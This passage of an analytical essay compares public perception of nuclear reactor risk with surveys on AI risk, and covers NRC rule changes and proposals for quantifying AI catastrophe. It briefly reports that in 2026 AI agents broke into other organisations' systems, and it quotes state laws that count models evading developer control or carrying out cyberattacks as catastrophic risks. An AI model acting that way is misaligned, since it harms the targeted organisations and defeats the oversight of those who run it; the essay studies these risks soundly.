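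The goals also leave out contaminated land. In 1997 NRC staff cited Chernobyl as evidence that contamination could be one of an accident's main effects on society, but in 2000 they advised against a numerical goal because their methods for predicting contamination were too weak. The Commission reconsidered the question after Fukushima, where more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. In 2013 it decided to update its guidance on costs and benefits, but ruled that economic losses should not have the same status as public health and safety. The policy has not changed since 1986.

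Few members of the public can have known about any of this. Eight weeks after the Chernobyl disaster, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported the commissioners' approval of the goals in three sentences. It mentioned the 0.1 per cent limit for cancer but did not convert it into an individual's yearly chance of dying. The goals gave engineers and regulators a common standard, but there is no sign that they won over the public.

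### The 2025 order and the new rules

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. He wanted American nuclear capacity to grow from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. In the order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), he accused the agency of protecting Americans from "the most remote risks" without proper regard for the costs. He added that other energy sources also carry risks, such as pollution. Critics of reactor closures make the same argument when they count deaths from coal.

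Trump also told the NRC to reconsider how it calculates the harm from small doses of radiation. The agency uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. Regulators commonly put the risk of fatal cancer at about 5 per cent per sievert, the standard unit of dose. If a million people each received one-thousandth of a sievert, the NRC's yearly limit for a member of the public, expected deaths would be:

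1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50

Most of the people exposed in a reactor accident receive small doses, so estimates of deaths depend heavily on how the model treats small doses. If such doses were harmless, the expected deaths from them would be zero.

The NRC kept the model in the rule it proposed in July 2026, and found that the evidence did not support naming a dose below which radiation is categorically safe (Mondaq, *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework*, 2026). But it proposed to drop the requirement to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. For 50 years, a dose limit has set the maximum exposure, and ALARA has required facilities to stay as far below it as practical (McDermott, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, 2026). National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation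 Protection Rules* (2026) reports that the dose limits would stay the same, although Mondaq lists higher thresholds for some public doses and releases.

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said that the proposal would make the rules clearer without lowering safety standards. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that it would expose workers and the public to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money" (The Daily Record, *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, 2026). Lyman has a point, because if harm is proportional to dose, as the NRC still accepts, any increase in exposure raises expected deaths, even below the limit. The increase may be small enough for the savings to justify it, but a fixed limit alone gives an operator no reason to check whether they do.

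In March 2026 the NRC also approved an optional licensing route for new reactor designs, known as Part 53, that makes probabilistic risk assessment central. Under the older rules, the method mostly supplemented fixed requirements. Campbell (2026) notes in *Navigating Nuclear* that applicants now propose their own risk measures and targets. The risk calculations that the NRC told its staff to treat with caution in 1979 have become a main basis for licensing, though the public has had little part in the change.

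In October the NRC made it easier for companies to reuse evidence from demonstration reactors that the energy or defence departments had already authorised. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that supporters called the traditional route slow and expensive, while opponents feared the change could weaken independent civilian review. The agency said it would still review every application independently. It has also been losing staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were the most experienced.

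Two rules followed in November. One sets strict deadlines for hearings in which outsiders contest a licence (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The other would narrow the work of the advisory committee that drafted the first safety goals. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would lose its authority to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. That change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

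Judi Greenwald of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes nuclear energy, argued in *Reconsidering US Radiation Protection Framework Under Executive Order 14300* (2026) that changes to radiation rules should follow the best science and a process that maintains public trust. Slovic's study of trust suggests why the process could matter. The good news that most impressed his students was that local people would have the power to close a plant. Faster hearings and a narrower advisory committee reduce outside scrutiny. No reactor licensed under the newest rules has operated yet, so nobody knows whether the rules will reduce support for the industry.

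### Do risk comparisons persuade people?

Engineers have often responded to fear of reactors by comparing risks, as Wilson did with living near a reactor and eating peanut butter. In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic advised against many such comparisons in *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, a manual for managers of chemical plants. They sorted comparisons into five ranks by how acceptable they expected the public to find them.

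They gave the highest rank to comparisons of the same risk at two different times, of a risk with an official standard, and of different estimates of the same risk. The lowest rank went to comparisons between unrelated risks, such as a factory's emissions and smoking. A neighbour who chooses to smoke has not agreed to breathe the factory's emissions, and she may hear the comparison as an attempt to tell her what she should accept.

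The manual included 14 sample statements for the manager of an imaginary plant that released ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Roth, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues asked four groups of people to judge how acceptable each statement was. They found no correlation between those judgments and the manual's ranking.

This result cast doubt on advice that many officials had adopted. But it does not show that comparisons work, because participants judged whether a statement was acceptable, not whether it made them less worried. They also did not live next to a plant. A comparison that seems harmless in a questionnaire might still anger people at a public meeting, particularly if they already distrust the manager.

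Later researchers gave people figures about nuclear power itself. Fleishman, Bruine de Bruin and Morgan (2010), in *Informed Public Preferences for Electricity Portfolios with CCS and Other Low-Carbon Technologies*, recruited 60 people from community groups in Pittsburgh. They studied balanced materials on the costs, risks and benefits of ten ways to supply or save electricity, and assumed that Congress had required lower carbon emissions from new power plants. They ranked nuclear power second, behind energy efficiency. The study had no comparison group without the materials, so it cannot show how much the information changed participants' views, or whether the risk figures mattered more than the carbon limit.

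Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) came closer to isolating dread in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*. They asked more than 1,200 Americans to choose a mix of energy sources for 2050 and gave them figures on the risk of fatal accidents. Only some participants saw the names of the technologies. The researchers estimated that dread led people to choose 40 per cent less nuclear power than they otherwise would have.

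On this evidence, the word "nuclear" still affects people's choices when they are given accident figures. The researchers attributed the difference to dread, but the name also reminds people of radioactive waste and nuclear weapons, which figures for accident deaths don't cover. Some participants may have chosen less nuclear power for those reasons, and others may not have believed the figures.

South Korea tried a much longer exercise in 2017, when its government asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6. In an opening survey of about 20,000 people, 37 per cent wanted to resume construction, 28 per cent wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. After a month of study and a weekend of debate between the two sides, 59.5 per cent of the panel voted to resume. But 53 per cent wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long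 run. The government had already spent heavily on the reactors, and that may have persuaded some people to vote for finishing them whatever they thought of the risk.

The Korean panel suggests that people can change their minds about a reactor when they have time, hear from both sides and know that their decision counts. Deliberating under those conditions is very different from reading that a reactor is safer than lightning.

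### What moved public opinion

American opinion has changed a great deal, but not in step with the risk estimates. CBS News, at first with the *New York Times*, has asked people since the 1970s whether they approve of building more nuclear plants:

| Date of poll | Approved of building more plants |
|---|---|
| July 1977 | 69% |
| April 1979, after Three Mile Island | 46% |
| 1986, after Chernobyl | 34% |
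| 2008 | 57% |
| March 2011, after Fukushima | 43% |

The first row is evidence against the claim that dread had already turned the country against reactors. In the late 1970s, League of Women Voters members rated nuclear power the riskiest of 30 hazards, while more than two-thirds of Americans wanted more of it. The League's members were not typical Americans, but people can also want a technology they consider dangerous if they think they need the electricity.

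Support fell after each accident. The table probably exaggerates the immediate effect, since other events could have changed opinion in the nearly two years between the first two polls. Still, the falls fit the idea of a signal event.

For *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Visschers and Siegrist (2013) surveyed the same 790 Swiss residents five months before Fukushima and straight afterwards. Acceptance and trust both fell. But at both times, people's views depended on the benefits they saw in nuclear power as well as the risks, and those who had trusted the industry more than others did before the accident tended to do so afterwards too. The researchers thought discussing the benefits was the most promising way to influence acceptance.

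Gallup's polls also suggest that benefits matter. In 2010, 62 per cent of respondents favoured nuclear energy as one way to provide electricity. Support was 57 per cent both just after Fukushima and a year later. Although there had been no new accident, it fell to 44 per cent in 2016, when Gallup found a majority opposed for the first time. Gallup attributed the fall to cheap petrol and less worry about energy shortages.

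By 2025 support had recovered to 61 per cent. The Pew Research Center found a similar rise in support for building more plants, from 43 per cent of Americans in 2020 to 59 per cent in 2025.

Public opinion in other countries shifted towards nuclear power when energy became expensive after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In February 2023 a poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found 51 per cent of Japanese voters in favour of restarting idle reactors, the first majority since Fukushima. Two months later Germany closed its last three reactors, and 59 per cent of Germans in a poll for the broadcaster ARD said this was the wrong decision.

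Climate change has helped too, though people often accept nuclear power for that reason only reluctantly. In a 2005 survey by Poortinga, Pidgeon and Lorenzoni, 54 per cent of British people said they would accept new nuclear stations if they helped to limit climate change, but about three-quarters thought renewable energy or using less energy was a better answer. Climate cannot be the whole explanation in the United States, because Republicans worry less about it than Democrats do but support nuclear power more. In 2025 Pew found that 69 per cent of Republicans wanted more reactors, compared with 52 per cent of Democrats.

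Time without an accident probably helped support for nuclear power recover between 1986 and 2008, but it cannot explain the later fall to 2016. Support could also recover without dread disappearing first. In 2012 most Americans told Gallup that they favoured nuclear power, although respondents in 2013 still rated it the most dreaded of 30 hazards.

### Why utilities cancelled reactors

American reactor orders collapsed before public support did. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 4 in 1975 and 2 in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 could have contributed to later cancellations, but it could not have caused the fall in orders.

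American utilities cancelled reactors largely because demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Americans' use of electricity had grown by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it in a decade. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to between 2 and 3 per cent a year. A utility with 10,000 megawatts of power stations would need about ten new 1,000-megawatt reactors in a decade at 7 per cent growth, but only about three at 2.5 per cent. If it had already ordered ten, it would probably cancel several, however safe they were.

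Reactors were also becoming more expensive, and high interest rates made each year of delay more costly. Safety rules added to the expense, so public fear may have raised costs by pushing regulators to make them stricter. But *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that safety regulation only partly explained why the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that falling productivity on building sites also contributed.

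Something similar happened when the industry tried to revive itself. Support in Gallup's polling peaked in 2010, and the NRC licensed 14 large reactors over the following decade. Utilities finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, for more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate. They abandoned two more in South Carolina in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Cheap natural gas and flat demand discouraged them from building the rest. This also counts against Trump's claim that the NRC's fear of remote risks was the main obstacle, because utilities did not build most of the reactors it approved.

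In some places the public did stop a reactor. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent against opening a finished plant at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. On Long Island, New York, officials refused after the Three Mile Island accident to take part in evacuation plans for the Shoreham plant because they doubted that people could leave the island in time. In 1989 the owner agreed to close the plant, which had cost nearly $6 billion and had never operated commercially. A lower estimate of the chance of a meltdown would not have answered the officials' objection, which was about what would happen to residents if one occurred.

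## How the public perceives the risks of AI

In the past few years, psychologists and political scientists have surveyed thousands of people in Europe and the United States about the risks of AI. The surveys suggest that many people see considerable risk in AI and want governments to limit it. They are weaker evidence about whether people dread AI as they dread nuclear reactors, because most did not measure dread or compare AI with other technologies.

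### Generative AI among seven digital threats

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, came closest to repeating the older surveys. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital threats from 1 to 7 for overall risk. The workers also rated each threat on nine scales, five for dread and four for unfamiliarity. These were the average scores:

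| Threat | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of online credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar threat, but it ranked only fourth for dread and second from last for overall risk. Similarly, people in the 2013 survey of 30 hazards tended to rate the less familiar ones as less risky.

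Individual answers show a similar pattern. Workers who dreaded generative AI more also considered it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, so dread explained about 22 per cent of the variation in their risk ratings. Unfamiliarity explained almost none of it, with a correlation of −0.05.

Even workers with technical knowledge did not see generative AI as well understood. When the researchers sorted the workers into four groups by their answers, the group with the most self-rated expertise in cybersecurity still gave generative AI a score of 4.07 for how unknown it seemed, and gave no other threat more than 2.93.

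Generative AI's low risk rating may be partly due to how the list described it. Most of the other items were crimes or harms, but Carbone and colleagues defined generative AI as a technology that creates text, images and video. The two other items that described ordinary uses of technology, internet browsing and sharing information on social media, also had lower risk ratings than the rest. Workers might have rated "fraud using generative AI" much higher.

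The dread score is also a poor measure of fear. It averages ratings of how terrifying, fatal, uncontrollable and involuntary a threat is, and of how many people it affects. Someone who isn't afraid of generative AI could still give it a moderate score because it affects many people who did not choose it. *Public health crisis as a stress test* also reports that lack of control and involuntary exposure did not always group with dread in its surveys of diseases and vaccines.

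### What Germans expect from AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked about a much wider range of possible effects. They surveyed 1,100 people chosen to resemble the German population. Each person judged a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI improves our health". They rated how likely each statement was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall.

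The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral. The average was 35 for risk, −5 for usefulness and −20 for the overall judgment. The statements rated riskiest were that criminals would misuse AI (68), that AI would supervise people's private lives (67) and that it would determine warfare (66). The statements rated least risky were that AI would be humorous (−23) and that it would create valuable art (−11).

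AI administering justice and AI making political decisions also had risk ratings above 60. Apart from warfare, most of these developments would do harm that a count of deaths would largely leave out, such as a loss of privacy or of control over important decisions.

Across the 71 statements, perceived risk had almost no relationship with perceived likelihood (the correlation was 0.15, too small to distinguish from chance). People thought it unlikely that AI would decide about our death (−33) but rated this as riskier than self-driving cars (51 versus 36), which they thought very likely (69).

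This could be the probability neglect that Sunstein described. But people may have thought they were meant to rate how bad each development would be if it happened. In that case, they were right to leave its likelihood out of their answers.

### How AI experts differ from the public

For Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, the researchers put the same statements to 119 academics who worked on AI, most of them in Germany. The average ratings were:

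| Judgment | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Risky | 19 | 35 |
| Useful | 15 | −5 |
| Positive overall | −4 | −20 |

The researchers then estimated how much each group's views of risk and usefulness contributed to its overall judgment:

public: overall = −3.6 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × usefulness

experts: overall = −10.1 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × usefulness

The public weighted usefulness about twice as heavily as risk, and the experts about three times as heavily. Brauner and colleagues conclude that the two groups differ in their ratings and in how they balance risks against benefits.

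However, the difference in weighting explains very little of the gap in overall judgments. If we put the public's average ratings into the experts' equation, we get −10.1 − 0.20 × 35 + 0.62 × (−5), or about −20, which is the same as the public's actual score. The gap comes from the ratings, mainly those of usefulness. The 20-point difference in usefulness accounts for about 13 points of the gap under either equation, while the 15-point difference in risk accounts for 3 to 6 points.

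This suggests that much of the disagreement would remain even if the public were persuaded that AI is safer. People would also have to believe that AI was useful to them. Acceptance of nuclear power in Switzerland similarly depended on perceived benefits as well as risks.

The experts did not consider everything about AI safer than the public did. The next table gives the risk ratings for some of the statements:

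| What AI might do | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Fly airliners by itself, including takeoff and landing | −13 | 37 |
| Drive cars by itself | −11 | 36 |
| Decide on medical treatments | 13 | 46 |
| Escape human control | 44 | 57 |
| Be misused by criminals | 78 | 68 |
| Write news by itself | 70 | 50 |
| Favour certain groups of people | 62 | 38 |

The experts were much less worried about AI in cars and aircraft, but seemed more worried about crime, news and discrimination. Each person saw only 15 statements, so each expert average comes from about 25 people. Their answers varied so much that a gap of less than about 25 points could easily be due to chance. The differences over cars, aircraft and medical treatments are probably real, but those in the last four rows may not be.

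The experts were also younger, with a median age of 36.5 compared with 51 for the public, and 78 per cent of them were men. Among the public, older people saw somewhat more risk in AI, so age may explain a small part of the gap. Men and women hardly differed. More than half of the experts described their knowledge of AI as basic or said only that they were well-informed, so a study limited to leading researchers might have given different results.

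In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States and found a larger gap between the two groups. It identified the experts mainly through their work at AI conferences. Among the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Half of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI, but only 15 per cent of the experts did.

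The two groups agreed much more about regulation. In both groups, more than half worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. Evidently, some experts expect AI to do more good than harm and still want stricter rules for it.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 Americans with those of the 100 people *Time* magazine named the most influential in AI in 2023. The public feared that AI would get out of control, while the influential people talked more about regulation. The researchers suspected that the influential people did this to draw attention away from making money, but the comparison cannot establish their motives. The influential people's views came from magazine interviews about their work, whereas the public answered direct questions about hopes and fears, which could explain some of the difference.

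### Extinction and more immediate harms

The surveys give little sign that most people judge AI by the possibility that it will wipe out humanity, although this might be expected of people who judge nuclear power by its worst accident.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from mid-2023. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral. The averages were 3.86 for "AI is likely to cause human extinction", 4.39 for AI possibly harming them personally, 4.94 for harm to people in the United States and 5.07 for harm to future generations.

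The wording makes extinction look less worrying than the other harms, because to express concern respondents had to consider extinction likely but only had to agree that AI "may be" harmful in the other ways. Answers about extinction also varied widely, so an average close to neutral does not mean that most people were undecided.

The German survey is even harder to interpret on this point. The public gave AI destroying humanity a risk rating of 42, well below the 67 for AI supervising private life. The experts rated the risk of AI destroying humanity at 31 and thought it very unlikely. The public's overall judgment of AI destroying humanity was −43, almost the same as for AI making people lonely. It is hard to believe the public thought the two equally bad. Some respondents may have dismissed the statement as science fiction, and others may have answered carelessly, since the typical respondent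 finished the survey in about ten minutes.

Some people worry that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain (University of Zurich, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, 2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, others about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits.

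Headlines about catastrophe increased participants' fear of one but did not reduce their concern about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried more about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about a future catastrophe.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not crowd out other concerns. It does not show what years of such coverage would do, or how people would react to a real disaster. Most Americans wanted more nuclear plants before Three Mile Island, so how concerned people are before an accident may not reliably predict how they will react after one.

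### Trust and support for regulation

The Americans in the 2023 survey had little trust in those responsible for AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, their trust averaged 3.42 for AI companies and 3.09 for governments. They leaned towards government regulation to slow AI development (4.90) and even towards a ban on developing AI smarter than humans (4.66).

Bullock and colleagues used these answers to test whether trust or perceived risk better predicted support for restrictions. Age, income, politics and other personal characteristics explained only 6 to 8 per cent of the differences in support. Adding trust raised this to between 20 and 28 per cent, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46 per cent. With everything else held constant, perceived risk predicted support for slowing or banning AI far better than any measure of trust.

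This seems to favour those who doubt that trust matters most, but trust and perceived risk overlap. People who trusted AI companies less saw more risk, with a correlation of −0.39. If distrust makes people think AI is risky, and that makes them want restrictions, the analysis counts much of distrust's effect as an effect of perceived risk. The survey cannot show whether distrust or perceived risk came first. The questions about harm and bans are also similar enough that someone who generally dislikes AI might agree with all of them.

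The researchers also found that people who trusted governments more were more likely to support restrictions, but only among people with the same level of trust in AI companies and AI systems. Without that adjustment, there was almost no relationship. Two of the three questions used to measure trust in governments were about whether they had the power to regulate AI, which someone could believe without trusting them to use that power well. When people simply said how much they trusted governments, those with more trust were somewhat less supportive of slowing AI down.

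People's views of AI may partly reflect how they see risk in general. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 American respondents to a Pew survey into four groups by their views of AI. They labelled the most worried group, 29 per cent of the total, "Extreme Alarm". The groups that were more concerned about AI also considered speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on the road more serious.

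Rafe and colleagues see this as support for cultural theory. A simpler possibility is that some people choose high ratings for almost anything. In either case, a person who gives AI a high rating may not be alarmed by AI itself.

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans viewed AI science and scientists more negatively than climate science or science in general, but were less politically divided about them. Their strongest concern was that AI would have unintended consequences. The political divide over AI could grow if one party made AI its cause, as happened with climate change.

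### Why it is hard to place AI beside reactors and cars

The surveys of nuclear power were informative partly because the same people rated reactors, cars, handguns and vaccinations on the same scales. Most research on AI instead compares statements about AI or different uses of it, so a risk rating of 35 for the average statement in Germany does not show whether the public considers AI more dangerous than a nuclear reactor.

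A set of ratings from 2024 covers AI, nuclear energy, vaccination and about a thousand other sources of risk. But researchers collected the ratings mainly to test whether computer analysis of language could predict how risky people consider something, not to explain how fear of AI differs from fear of nuclear reactors.

*Chapman University's The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11 (2025)* also includes AI in a mixed list. It reports how many Americans were "afraid" or "very afraid" of each item:

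| Fear | Afraid or very afraid |
|---|---|
| Biological warfare | 52.3% |
| AI replacing people in the workforce | 49.2% |
| Collapse of the electrical grid | 47.1% |
| Being unemployed | 44.6% |
| Climate change where they live | 41.5% |
| Becoming seriously ill | 41.2% |

More people feared that AI would replace workers than feared being unemployed themselves, so some of them were probably worried about other people or society. The comparison shows that fear of AI is common, but this item concerns jobs, and someone could fear losing her job to AI without expecting it to kill anybody.

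A single rating for AI would also combine very different hazards. Splitting nuclear power into separate hazards made little difference to the earlier maps, but the German ratings of AI ranged from −23 for a sense of humour to 68 for criminal misuse. Someone asked about "AI" in general might think of a chatbot, a weapon or a program that decides who gets a loan.

Survey results can conflict even within a narrower category such as medical AI. Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, asked people to judge the risks and social value of familiar AI applications. To the researchers' surprise, respondents considered medical applications such as assisted surgery the riskiest. Respondents in the German survey gave medical diagnosis a below-average risk rating of 21 and rated it the most useful item on the list. People may see a large difference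 between a program that suggests a diagnosis and one that helps to operate, and the label "medical AI" hides that difference.

### Whether concern falls as AI becomes familiar

If people fear AI partly because it is new, they should worry less as they get used to it. *AGI imagined* predicts that this will happen as people have good experiences with AI, institutions adopt it and governments regulate it, but assumes that AI's dangers do not materialise in the meantime.

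*A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence (2025)*, which covers AI built for specific tasks, names familiarity as one of the main influences on perceived risk, along with trust and privacy. It adds that little systematic research has examined how these perceptions form.

Within a single survey, the effect of familiarity looks small. Germans who felt better prepared to understand and use AI saw somewhat less risk in it, but the correlation was only −0.18, which means that feeling prepared accounted for about 3 per cent of the differences in perceived risk. In the American survey of 2023, people who used AI or heard about it more often also saw less risk, but this accounted for only about 1 per cent of the differences. Some of them may have used AI more because they were already less worried about it.

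Knowing more can also make people more concerned. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see greater risks. People who use a chatbot every day may stop finding it strange, but they also learn how often it makes mistakes.

Repeated surveys are a better test, and so far they do not support the prediction. Americans' views of AI science and scientists did not improve between 2024 and 2025, according to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, even though more people were using AI. One year is a short time, but Pew has asked a similar question for longer. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was still 50 per cent in June 2025. Between 2023 and 2025,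 the share who had used ChatGPT rose from 18 to 34 per cent.

Concern about AI rose around the time many people first encountered a capable chatbot, then hardly changed while use nearly doubled. Familiarity may have reassured some people while news about AI alarmed others, and a national average cannot separate the two effects. People still dreaded nuclear power after it had become more familiar, which is a reason not to expect familiarity alone to reduce concern about AI by much.

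All these surveys predate the summer of 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The break-ins could act as signal events, because they suggested that developers might lose control of more capable systems. If the public reacts as it did to reactor accidents, concern should have risen afterwards, even among people who use AI every day. The best test would be to question the same people before and after such an incident, as researchers in Switzerland did with Fukushima. Without that comparison, a rise in concern since 2025 could also be a reaction to job losses or to the companies' own warnings.

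## What a single number for AI risk would meet

AI has no official risk figure comparable to the reactor study's 1 in 5 billion. Several figures could fill that role: expected deaths, the probability of a catastrophe, the death toll at which an accident legally counts as catastrophic, and the result of a formal risk assessment. They measure different things, and people propose them for different decisions.

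### Numbers for different decisions

Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland who wants Australia to regulate AI, comes close to stating its risk in expected deaths. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), he compares the danger with five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year. He puts the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher, or 30,000 times higher on AI experts' estimates. Multiplying yearly flight deaths by those figures gives at least 600,000 expected deaths a year, or 4.5 million on the experts' estimates.

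Estimates of expected deaths from AI depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe, which Noetel does not define by a death toll. He cites forecasters who put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at between 2 and 12 per cent. Spread over 75 years, a 2 per cent chance gives about 2.2 million expected deaths a year if the catastrophe would kill everyone, but about 220,000 if it would kill a tenth of humanity.

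Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control of an AI far more intelligent than people before they build one. News Sniffer's archived news story *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* explains that he calls this the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. Compton said he had approved the first atomic bomb test after putting the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million. The world then had about 2.3 billion people, so even those odds meant nearly 800 expected deaths. Tegmark estimates the danger from such an AI at 90 per cent, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations*.

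A company with an estimate of AI risk still has to decide what level of risk should make it stop. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies and regulators set limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be, and consult them before starting a large training run or releasing a model. Other industries already use such limits. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In Britain, a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

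Koessler and colleagues think such limits would make it harder for a company to see the estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable. But they consider current estimates too unreliable to settle decisions. For now, they recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. In 2024, 16 companies promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable, but the agreement let them define these by capabilities instead of probabilities.

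Companies still mostly use capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Many also measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to some existing level, but they choose different starting points, which can hide a rise in the total. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 per cent and ten companies in turn each add 0.1 percentage points. If each measures from the level the previous company left, all ten can report a small increase even though the chance of a disaster has doubled to 2 per cent.

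### Death thresholds in California and New York

Two American states have written death tolls into their AI laws. California's SB 53, in the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

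- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 deaths (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An earlier draft of the California bill also used 100, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York amended its law in March 2026, and the amended text on the New York State Senate's website has the same definition as California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

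Neither law forbids a developer from creating such a risk. Both require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce it, and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The death toll therefore determines which dangers a company must examine, but doesn't limit how much danger it may impose.

Neither law states a probability. A company and a regulator could agree that a model might kill 51 people and still disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance of this is "material". The threshold also treats 51 deaths the same as 8 billion, and a serious injury the same as a death. An accident that seriously injured 51 people would cross it, but one that killed 50 and injured nobody else would not.

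An expected-death measure can give the opposite priorities. A chatbot whose bad medical advice killed 1,000 people a year, one at a time, would have a high expected death toll but would not create a catastrophic risk under either law. The legislators singled out large accidents and loss of control, two of the qualities that survey researchers group under dread. They may have had reasons other than dread, such as leaving ordinary accidents to existing law.

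### Risk assessment without known parts

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers developers, evaluators and regulators a version of the method that Rasmussen's team used on reactors. An assessor begins with a system's features, such as its capabilities, subject knowledge and available tools, and looks for hazards that each could create. She traces how each hazard could lead to harm in society, then estimates its likelihood and severity in broad bands. She also records the evidence and assumptions behind her estimates so that others can challenge them. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

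Fault trees work less well for AI, because nobody can divide a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with a power grid. Developers also keep changing the system through further training, and it may fail in ways that no analyst has listed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare analysing such a system to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

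The probability bands avoid the false precision that the Lewis committee criticised, but they are wide. If an assessor puts the yearly chance of extinction between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, expected deaths range from 82,000 to 820,000 a year. The method can expose weak reasoning, but assessors using it still have no failure records to work from.

### From a probability of extinction to a death toll

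Extinction is the simplest case to convert into expected deaths, because the number of deaths would be everybody alive. With 8.2 billion people and a yearly probability p:

expected deaths a year = p × 8.2 billion

A yearly extinction risk of 1 in a million gives 8,200 expected deaths a year. A risk of 1 in 10,000 gives 820,000, which is near the world's road deaths, about 1.2 million a year according to the World Health Organization. But road deaths happen every year, while at a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of extinction there is a 99.5 per cent chance that nobody dies this way in the next fifty years.

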